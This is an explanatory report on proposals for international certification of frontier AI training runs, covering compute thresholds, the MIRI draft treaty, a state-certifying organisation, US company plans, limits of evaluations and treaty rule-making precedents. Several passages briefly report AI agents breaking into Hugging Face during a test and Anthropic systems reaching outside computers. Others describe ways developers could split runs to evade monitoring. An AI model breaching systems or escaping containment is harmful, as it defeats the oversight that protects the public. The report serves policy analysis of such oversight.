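# International bodies that certify frontier AI training runs: binding powers, partial adoption and emergency rules

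## Training runs, treaties and the proposals on the table

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and they answer to the law of the countries they work in. Several proposals would give part of that oversight to an international body, which would approve, monitor or halt the training of the most capable systems, or would certify the states that supervise it. As of December 2026 no such body exists, though there are UN forums, government testing institutes and a growing number of signed declarations. To judge how far these are from a body that could stop a training run, readers need to know what a training run is and how a state takes on a legal obligation.

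### What a training run is and who can carry one out

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the parameters. In the first phase, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. In later phases, known as reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. These later phases also count as training, and a rule that covered only the first phase would miss much of what makes a finished model capable.

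Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The first phase of training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would last three million seconds, or about five weeks. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Such thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it begins, while a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists.

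AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the European Union's share at 5%. The Forum still argues that middle-sized economies could train competitive frontier models if they pooled chips, talent and data, citing more than €20 billion of existing and planned European capacity. If the Forum is right, an agreement between only the United States and China would not cover all frontier training for long.

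A developer can also train a model on chips in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A single training run may therefore fall under the laws of both the developer's country and the country where the chips are, and any treaty on training would have to settle whose approval counts.

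### Why a run in one country concerns the others

A trained model is a file. Anyone who steals it, or downloads it if the developer has published it, can run it on suitable hardware anywhere, and customers abroad can use it over the internet without a copy. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), backed by governments and companies, reflects this in stating that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

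A model can also cause harm before anyone outside its developer has it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out sequences of actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during a test run by OpenAI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to that autumn's UN debates, cites the breach alongside a warning from the UN's scientific panel that current safeguards are "unravelling". The breach is the best available argument for rules that apply during training and testing, since a check at release would have come too late. But it was a break-in at one company, and the larger fears are forecasts. For example, *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, in The Indian Express, reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without more investment in safeguards, a swarm of agents could plausibly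 take control of the internet within six months to a year. Tanner and colleagues summarise the UN panel's response to those who would wait for firmer proof, which is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

Another complaint is about fairness, and it holds even if the forecasts are wrong. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in Geneva in July that most countries have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026).

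### How international law binds a state

International law has no legislature. Its main instrument is the treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules for treaties, is based on consent, so a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it.

A state usually accepts a treaty in two steps. First a representative signs the text, which commits the state to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Later the state ratifies the treaty by formally agreeing to be bound by it, in many countries only after parliament has approved. Even then, the treaty isn't binding until it enters into force, typically once a set number of states have ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states began signing in 1996, cannot enter into force until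 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and after thirty years it is still not in force.

An international organisation's decisions can bind its members only as far as its founding treaty allows. Members of the United Nations agreed in the Charter to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, so a state can be bound by a decision it never voted for. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on matters such as the budget. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a binding decision.

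A voluntary standard sets out conduct that states or companies may adopt and later abandon without breaking the law. Even a detailed standard may change little. In 2015, UN experts drew up 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. A columnist in The Indian Express observes that the norms are still voluntary two decades after the talks began, and that attacks on critical infrastructure continue.

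"Binding" here means that a legal obligation exists, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The obligation normally doesn't apply to companies directly. A treaty on training runs would oblige states to regulate their developers, and each state would then need national law to do so. In Britain, a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the constitutional procedure for treaties requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and Congress may also have to pass a statute. A state that fails to pass the necessary law cannot use that failure as an excuse to the other parties, but its companies can continue as before until the law passes.

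Current American policy shows how much national law would have to change. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting regime, Tanner and colleagues report. Leading AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House in September. The United States currently has no licensing system for an international body to certify, and no office with a general power to carry out that body's order to halt a training run.

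### The bodies that come nearest

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, and neither has any authority over developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit, and it publishes an annual assessment of the evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations, saying these would politicise the evidence. This may well protect the panel's standing, but it also means that governments get no advice on where to set a limit from the UN's main source of scientific judgement on AI.

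The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart, a forum for discussion. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. According to Tanner and colleagues, its mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions and revealed a disagreement about the Dialogue's purpose. Governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A certifying body would depend on those same governments for its money and legal powers.

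AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, are closer to the technical work. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that the American and British institutes signed the first formal partnership in April 2024 and promised joint exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of institutes that November, without China. The network compares methods and runs joint tests, but it has no treaty basis and cannot demand entry to a laboratory. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues consider it unclear whether the access that developers grant under the June order will be used for those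 tests.

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July. Its stated purpose is cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion whose participants noted that no Western country had joined and thought the organisation offered few clear commitments.

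### The calls of autumn 2026

Calls for stronger measures date back to at least 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, 27 governments and the European Union undertook to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risk (Computer Weekly, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*). In September 2025, scientists and former politicians asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" (quoted in Semafor, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*). One signatory, former Irish president Mary Robinson, returned to the subject a year later with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 17 September 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. These two precedents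 differ greatly in legal force, since international inspectors check nuclear material under binding agreements, while the World Health Organization mostly makes recommendations in an epidemic.

Four days later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a statement that has become the reference point for governments. The text and signatories are listed on the President of the Republic of Finland's page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Two of them are Finnish and one heads the European Commission, so they represented 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Some press reports give the number as "22 countries" because they count leaders. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at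 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China and India did not sign, and neither did Britain or France at the launch.

The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They name no thresholds, two years after the Seoul summit, and the power to convene states would not include the power to stop a training run. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates no agency. Stubb would like a body within the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he told Politico, in an interview relayed by DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul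 pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN would house it. Støre looked to the G7 and G20 as more focused forums.

On 9 November France put forward its own text, the Paris Call, which six countries and ten AI companies signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, which is the closest any of these documents comes to an ability to halt. But the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The Dutch government classes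 it as a diplomatic statement in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and it has no greater legal force.

Others ask for more. The columnist in The Indian Express would leave most of an AI regime as guidance but make a few duties binding from the start, including advance notice of large training runs and independent testing of models above an agreed compute threshold. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies before both development and release, and to bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A practical advantage of his proposal is that a state can close its own market without waiting for a treaty, though the pressure this puts on a developer depends on the market's size. Some researchers have drafted complete treaties.

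### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of this would cover most of the world's AI computing power unless the United States and China took part, and the two have chosen to deal with each other directly. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York, but kept chip export controls out of the offer (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, the governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

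In early November, Bessent described the US-China AI dialogue as established. He expected the two sides to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI there on 19 November, but press accounts of the visit leave it unclear whether officials held a separate session.

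Bessent said after the talks that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions limits on training.

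Trump said that week that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Separate national rules would be compatible with both remarks, but it is hard to see how an international body with power over American training runs could be.

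## What would be certified: a training run, a model, a developer or a state

An international body could certify training runs, finished models, the companies that build them, or the national regulators that supervise those companies. President Trump's objection to "globalist" rules applies most strongly to a foreign inspector in an American data centre, and much less to an audit of an American agency. What the body certifies will therefore partly determine which states accept it. It also determines how early the body can act and what evidence it needs.

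### Certificates, licences, audits and standards

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that something meets a stated standard. A standard is a list of requirements, and anyone may write one. An audit is an examination against the standard, and the resulting report may list many failures. A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments often make a certificate a condition of a licence, but one can exist without the other. A timber company may sell wood without a sustainability certificate, and a government may refuse a licence to a company that has every required certificate, for example on security grounds.

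Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether a state or developer keeps to the rules, and it does not require a certificate. Under the Cold War missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other without a third party certifying either. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a similar purpose, which is to give each country confidence that the other is upholding a shared commitment. Verification has to continue for as long as the rules apply, whereas a certificate records a finding made on a particular day. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) hold that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and a certifier would depend on this being possible.

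Certifiers also need to be checked. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in the timber trade, where the Forest Stewardship Council sets the standard, more than forty certification bodies audit forestry companies against it, and a separate accreditation body audits the certifiers. In aviation, shipping and nuclear power, a single international organisation writes the standards and does at least part of the auditing. Frontier AI would probably have to start with a single organisation too, because so few people outside the companies know how to test the models.

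The main candidates for a certificate differ in what it would attest and in how early it would come:

| Object | What the certificate would attest | When the body would issue it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The planned computation stays within set limits and uses permitted methods | Before training starts | The developer, or the state that reported the run |
| Model | The finished model stayed below set danger levels in specified tests | After training and before release | The developer, for one version of the model |
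| Developer | The company has adequate security, staff vetting and safety procedures | Before the company trains large models, with regular renewal | The company |
| State | National law contains the agreed standards, and a regulator can enforce them | After an audit of the regulator, with regular renewal | The government |

A regime could cover several of these at once. In civil aviation, national authorities approve aircraft designs and certify airlines, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the national authorities.

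### A training run: the MIRI draft

The fullest plan for approving individual runs is the complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. The treaty is meant to stop anyone building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which may take decades. It therefore forbids most of the runs that a frontier developer would want certified.

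The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and are monitored, and smaller runs are unrestricted. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³. A developer can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic, because the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

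If a company plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, its government sends a report to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical staff, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The staff read the data under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and may refuse the run if their access is too limited. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Training can't begin until both have agreed in writing, and either may refuse or ask for changes.

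Once the run is under way, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. The company may make small, pre-approved changes to the procedure but must report them. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the body can order a pause. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including runs above 10²⁴. A council that initially consists of the United States and China can veto the body's decisions.

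The inspectors' approval works as a licence, but they attest only that the computation is of a certain size and that the code contains nothing outside the list, not that the model will be safe. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the finished model's capabilities, and they use FLOP as a proxy for these.

An earlier version of the draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. It uses the same numbers but a much more lenient procedure. A single international agency, the ISIA, receives the report, and if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, though states may appeal against excessive delay. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council. The agency keeps what it learns about a declared run confidential unless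 it finds a violation.

In the November draft, silence no longer counts as consent, and the technical body shares information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing so each can check them independently. These changes make it harder for a run to go ahead unchecked. They also make it much harder to imagine an American company agreeing, since a Chinese inspector would see its code. The approved list limits what could be stolen, because a secret new method would not be on it. The training data would still be exposed to some degree, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge leaks of sensitive information as one of their plan's drawbacks.

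### Two runs, worked through

The estimate of six FLOP per parameter for each training token shows where particular models would fall. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 24 times the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. It is also above 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Under the EU law, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but does not need permission to train it.

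A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens is far smaller:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

A run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is about a seventeenth of the EU figure, so the presumption would not apply. Under the MIRI draft, the same run needs two inspectors' signatures. A developer who wanted to avoid them would have to use unmonitored chips, and the draft allows private owners to keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside declared facilities. The draft calculates, with optimistic assumptions about efficiency, that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP. The larger run would take 60 times as long, or a little over 14 months, so a developer willing to wait that long could evade inspection.

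The inspectors would also need to know how the model works to do this calculation, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the figure in the MIRI draft. Counting all the parameters would make the result eighteen times too high.

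DeepSeek-V3 is itself over the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. As a result, no frontier run could get approval in the ordinary way. Governments that wanted to certify frontier training rather than end it could borrow the procedure, but they would have to raise the limits, probably by a factor of a hundred or more.

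Any fixed compute threshold would go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today would take about 9 × 10²³ in three years, and the training run would need only approval instead of being banned. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. A treaty without that restriction would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and would cover more developers each time.

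### A model or a developer: the American proposals

In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies each published a plan for regulation. Görgen (2026) compares the plans in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* and notes that those who would be regulated had designed the institutions themselves. Two of the three plans would apply to finished models.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that decides whether an aircraft design may fly. Independent testers would examine models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's framework sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and would give the government legal authority to block or delay a dangerous model's deployment, according to Quartz (2026). The threshold determines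 only which models must be tested, and whether they pass depends on the test results. A badly chosen threshold would therefore do less damage than in the MIRI draft, as long as it is too low rather than too high.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposal starts from the premise that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human may be only a few years away. Developers would send a new model to the body up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis as writing, frontier models "would be required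 to pass it to be deployed in the US market". A pass would then amount to a certificate and, because US deployment depended on it, a licence.

Hassabis would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores rather than by compute. This avoids a threshold that becomes outdated as algorithms improve, but a developer won't know whether its model qualifies until it has trained the model, so the rule could not be used to approve runs in advance.

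In July the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body modeled on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated. FINRA has a partial safeguard, a requirement that public members outnumber industry members on its board. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis wants independent technical experts and the open-source community on the new body's board, but he would still have the leading AI companies fund it.

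A certificate for a model would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in or the other testing incidents that Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes. In one of them, Anthropic's systems reached outside computers because a configuration error had given them internet access. These accidents depended as much on how the companies ran their tests as on the models. A certificate for the developer could cover testing practices, for instance by attesting that the company isolates untested models from outside networks.

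Existing proposals and pledges offer plenty of material for such a standard. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would set containment standards for developers and testers of models with advanced hacking abilities, and keep a registry of serious incidents. Hassabis would encourage frontier developers to vet key staff, meet an internal security standard, publish technical details and fund safety research properly, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The companies behind the Paris Call promised to allow some independent testing, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes, but nobody is responsible for certifying that they do.

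A developer with exemplary procedures can still produce a model with unexpected abilities, so certifying developers could supplement model testing but couldn't replace it.

### A state: the International AI Organization

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions and have no dealings with companies. It would examine whether a state has written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them, so a state with excellent laws that nobody applies would fail. The proposal is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and assesses states on their statutes and on eleven practical outcomes.

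They give several reasons for choosing states, the most important of which is secrecy. An inspector who checks a frontier company thoroughly enough to judge its safety will learn how it builds its models. Other governments might use the inspectorate to acquire this knowledge, as some are believed to have acquired nuclear knowledge through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If American officials inspect American companies and the IAIO inspects only the officials, the companies' secrets can stay in the United States. A national regulator can also act on a violation immediately, whereas the IAEA has to refer serious cases to the Security Council, where the response depends on politics. Each state can also fit the standards to its own legal system.

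The plan relies less on international law than the MIRI draft does. States would not have to grant the IAIO specific powers by treaty, because the pressure to comply would come from certified states' own trade rules. Small states that could not afford a technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, but they would still impose any penalties themselves.

As an example of what the standards might contain, Trager and colleagues suggest that each certified state should require three kinds of licence. The first is for developing and deploying frontier models above a size such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and the regulator would receive information before training begins. The second is for companies that train on a large scale, and depends on their security and past compliance. The third is for data centres with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips, which may not rent computing power to unlicensed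 developers. A state's certificate would therefore rest on national decisions about runs, models and companies. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, where this proposal would only require a licence.

An American agency modelled on the FAA, along the lines Amodei proposes, would have statutory authority and the power to block a model, which is most of what the IAIO would look for. A FINRA-like body would fall short in its voluntary phase, since a state can hardly claim to enforce rules that companies are free to ignore. It might qualify later, but the IAIO would have to audit both the industry body and the federal agency above it. Both proposals also focus on release, while the 2023 standards would require the regulator to be informed before training, so even the stricter FAA-like agency would meet only part of them. The European Union already imposes binding duties for large models,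 but it does not require a licence for training either.

Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI both include an international role in their plans. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis's body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Altman proposes a US-led forum that would set global standards and make access to the technology conditional on accepting them. Both plans would put the United States, the country with the most to certify, in charge of the certifying body. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

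The IAIO also has weaknesses. In their 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues limit it to civilian AI, which excludes anything a state builds directly for its armed forces or intelligence services. Because states don't share their secrets, the standard-setters would also lack relevant knowledge. If one company found a way to train ten times more efficiently, a limit set in FLOP would become far too lax, but the company's government would hesitate to tell an international body why. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a tighter standard without giving the technical reason, but concede that this would persuade fewer people.

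Withdrawing a whole country's certificate would also penalise companies that had followed the rules. If a single American company broke them and its regulator did little about it, the IAIO could in principle withdraw the certificate of the United States, and every careful company there would lose its standing too. An organisation that depended on American support would find reasons not to do this. The scheme seems more likely to keep middle-sized states up to standard than to discipline the two that matter most.

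### Reinforcement learning, split runs and late surprises

A certificate needs a fixed object, and AI development often doesn't have one. For example, a developer can continue training an existing model with reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft counts this as a training run, so a developer can't escape the rules by starting from an old model, and limits such further training to 10²³ FLOP. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes another six, so a model with 200 billion parameters would reach the limit after generating and learning from about 60 billion tokens.

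Scher and colleagues say they intend the lower limit for models that existed before the treaty, many of which are already public and cannot be recalled, but their definition of post-training also covers later training of new models. Suppose a developer gets approval for a first phase of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and then plans 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total, 8 × 10²³ FLOP, is below the threshold for the general ban, but the second phase alone exceeds the post-training limit, so the draft, read literally, forbids it. The EU's threshold is easier to apply here because it covers the cumulative computation behind a model.

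Developers could also avoid approval by splitting their work if each run is counted separately. A hundred consecutive runs of just under 10²² FLOP, each small enough to need no approval and continuing from the last, add up to almost 10²⁴. The draft's definition of a training run doesn't make clear when a chain of runs counts as one, so the draft relies mainly on controlling chips to prevent this. On the largest cluster that may remain unmonitored, the hundred runs would take two years. Ten such clusters working together could finish in about ten weeks, but the draft treats chips networked for a joint task as a single cluster, which would then have to be in a monitored facility. The difficulty is in finding the clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite hard.

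Trager and colleagues propose that data centres report customers who train frontier models, which could help a regulator notice when a developer splits a run among several providers. A certifier could go further and ask for a model's whole history, counting all the computation that contributed to its parameters. That would solve both problems unless a dishonest developer left out part of the history.

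The hardest case is a model that passes and later turns out to be dangerous. If more training is the cause, a new approval would be due. But users can also give a model new abilities by adding tools or prompting it better, without changing its parameters. The MIRI draft explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of training methods. It provides for evaluations of models trained in the monitored range, so its technical body might discover the new abilities, but the run's approval would not reveal them.

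Withdrawing a model's certificate might resemble an episode in June 2026. After reports that someone had bypassed the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. It could do this only because the models ran on computers it controlled. If a developer has published a model's parameters, copies will keep running even after the certifier revokes the certificate. A body that certified models would therefore have good reason to set a stricter test for models whose parameters the developer plans to publish.

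### What today's evaluations can support

The certificates that address danger most directly depend on evaluations, which test a model's abilities. Evaluations are much better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

Repeating the test gives limited assurance. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 300 times and never succeeds. A true success rate of 1% would still produce that result about one time in twenty, so the testers can't confidently claim a lower rate. That is weak assurance for a model that strangers will use millions of times a day. The calculation also holds only if the 300 attempts resemble what a determined attacker would try.

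Some tests have already reached the limit of what they can measure. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. In May 2026 it stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored "at least 16 hours". METR's tests could show that such a model can do long tasks, but not that its abilities stop at, say, 40 hours. A certifier could not reliably apply a rule that set its danger threshold at 40 hours until METR or somebody else built longer tasks.

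The Council on Foreign Relations article, two of whose authors formerly advised or served as AI chiefs at American government agencies, says there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. The article adds that certifying a system at a single moment does not work if the system changes between measurements. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

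Tests are still worth running despite these limits. A cautious body could usefully certify that named testers, with a stated degree of access, ran specified tasks on a given version of a model and found no sign of a listed ability. The certificate should expire on a set date, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or connects it to powerful new tools. It would give less assurance than an aircraft's certificate, which rests on decades of crash investigations and well-understood physics.

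Proposals for regulation tend to cover this work too briefly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds OpenAI's framework for federal rules far more specific about overriding other laws than about how to measure, where to set thresholds, or which institutions would do the assessing, although the rest of the framework depends on those three.

Testers also need access to the models, which companies currently grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Governments can also block access. CNA reported that, until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration barred American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. If one ally could block another's access by administrative decision,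 an international certifier would need a right of access that its members could not suspend at will.

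## How a body gets the power to make binding rules

A limit on training runs would have to be a binding rule, and so would a right of access that governments could not suspend at will. States can write such rules into a treaty, but AI changes much faster than parliaments ratify treaties. The usual solution is delegated rule-making, in which states consent once, by treaty, to let a body adopt later rules that bind them, within stated limits, without ratifying each one. Several treaties in force work this way, and they differ mainly in what it takes to stop a rule after the body has voted for it.

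### Aviation and shipping

Article 37 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), tasks ICAO with adopting standards on matters such as crew licensing, airworthiness and air traffic control. These standards now fill 19 technical annexes. Under Article 90, ICAO's council adopts or changes an annex by a two-thirds vote. The new text takes effect three months after the council sends it to the member states, or later if the council chooses, unless a majority of them register disapproval. The council has 36 members, so 24 governments can make a rule for all 193 member states, and 97 would have to object to stop it. A state can still notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

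Airliner tracking is an example of this procedure. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In November 2015 the council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes, and the standard applied from November 2018. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* explains that the annexes give countries a benchmark for their aviation laws, and that national regulators implement and enforce them, so ICAO did not itself impose the tracking standard on any airline.

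Shipping adopted a similar system after an older one failed. Amendments to the 1960 ship safety convention (SOLAS) needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the UN's shipping agency, the IMO. The 1974 convention therefore introduced tacit acceptance, under which a new rule binds every party that does not object before a deadline. *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze, 2025) describes the procedure as a key mechanism for meeting the changing needs of shipping.

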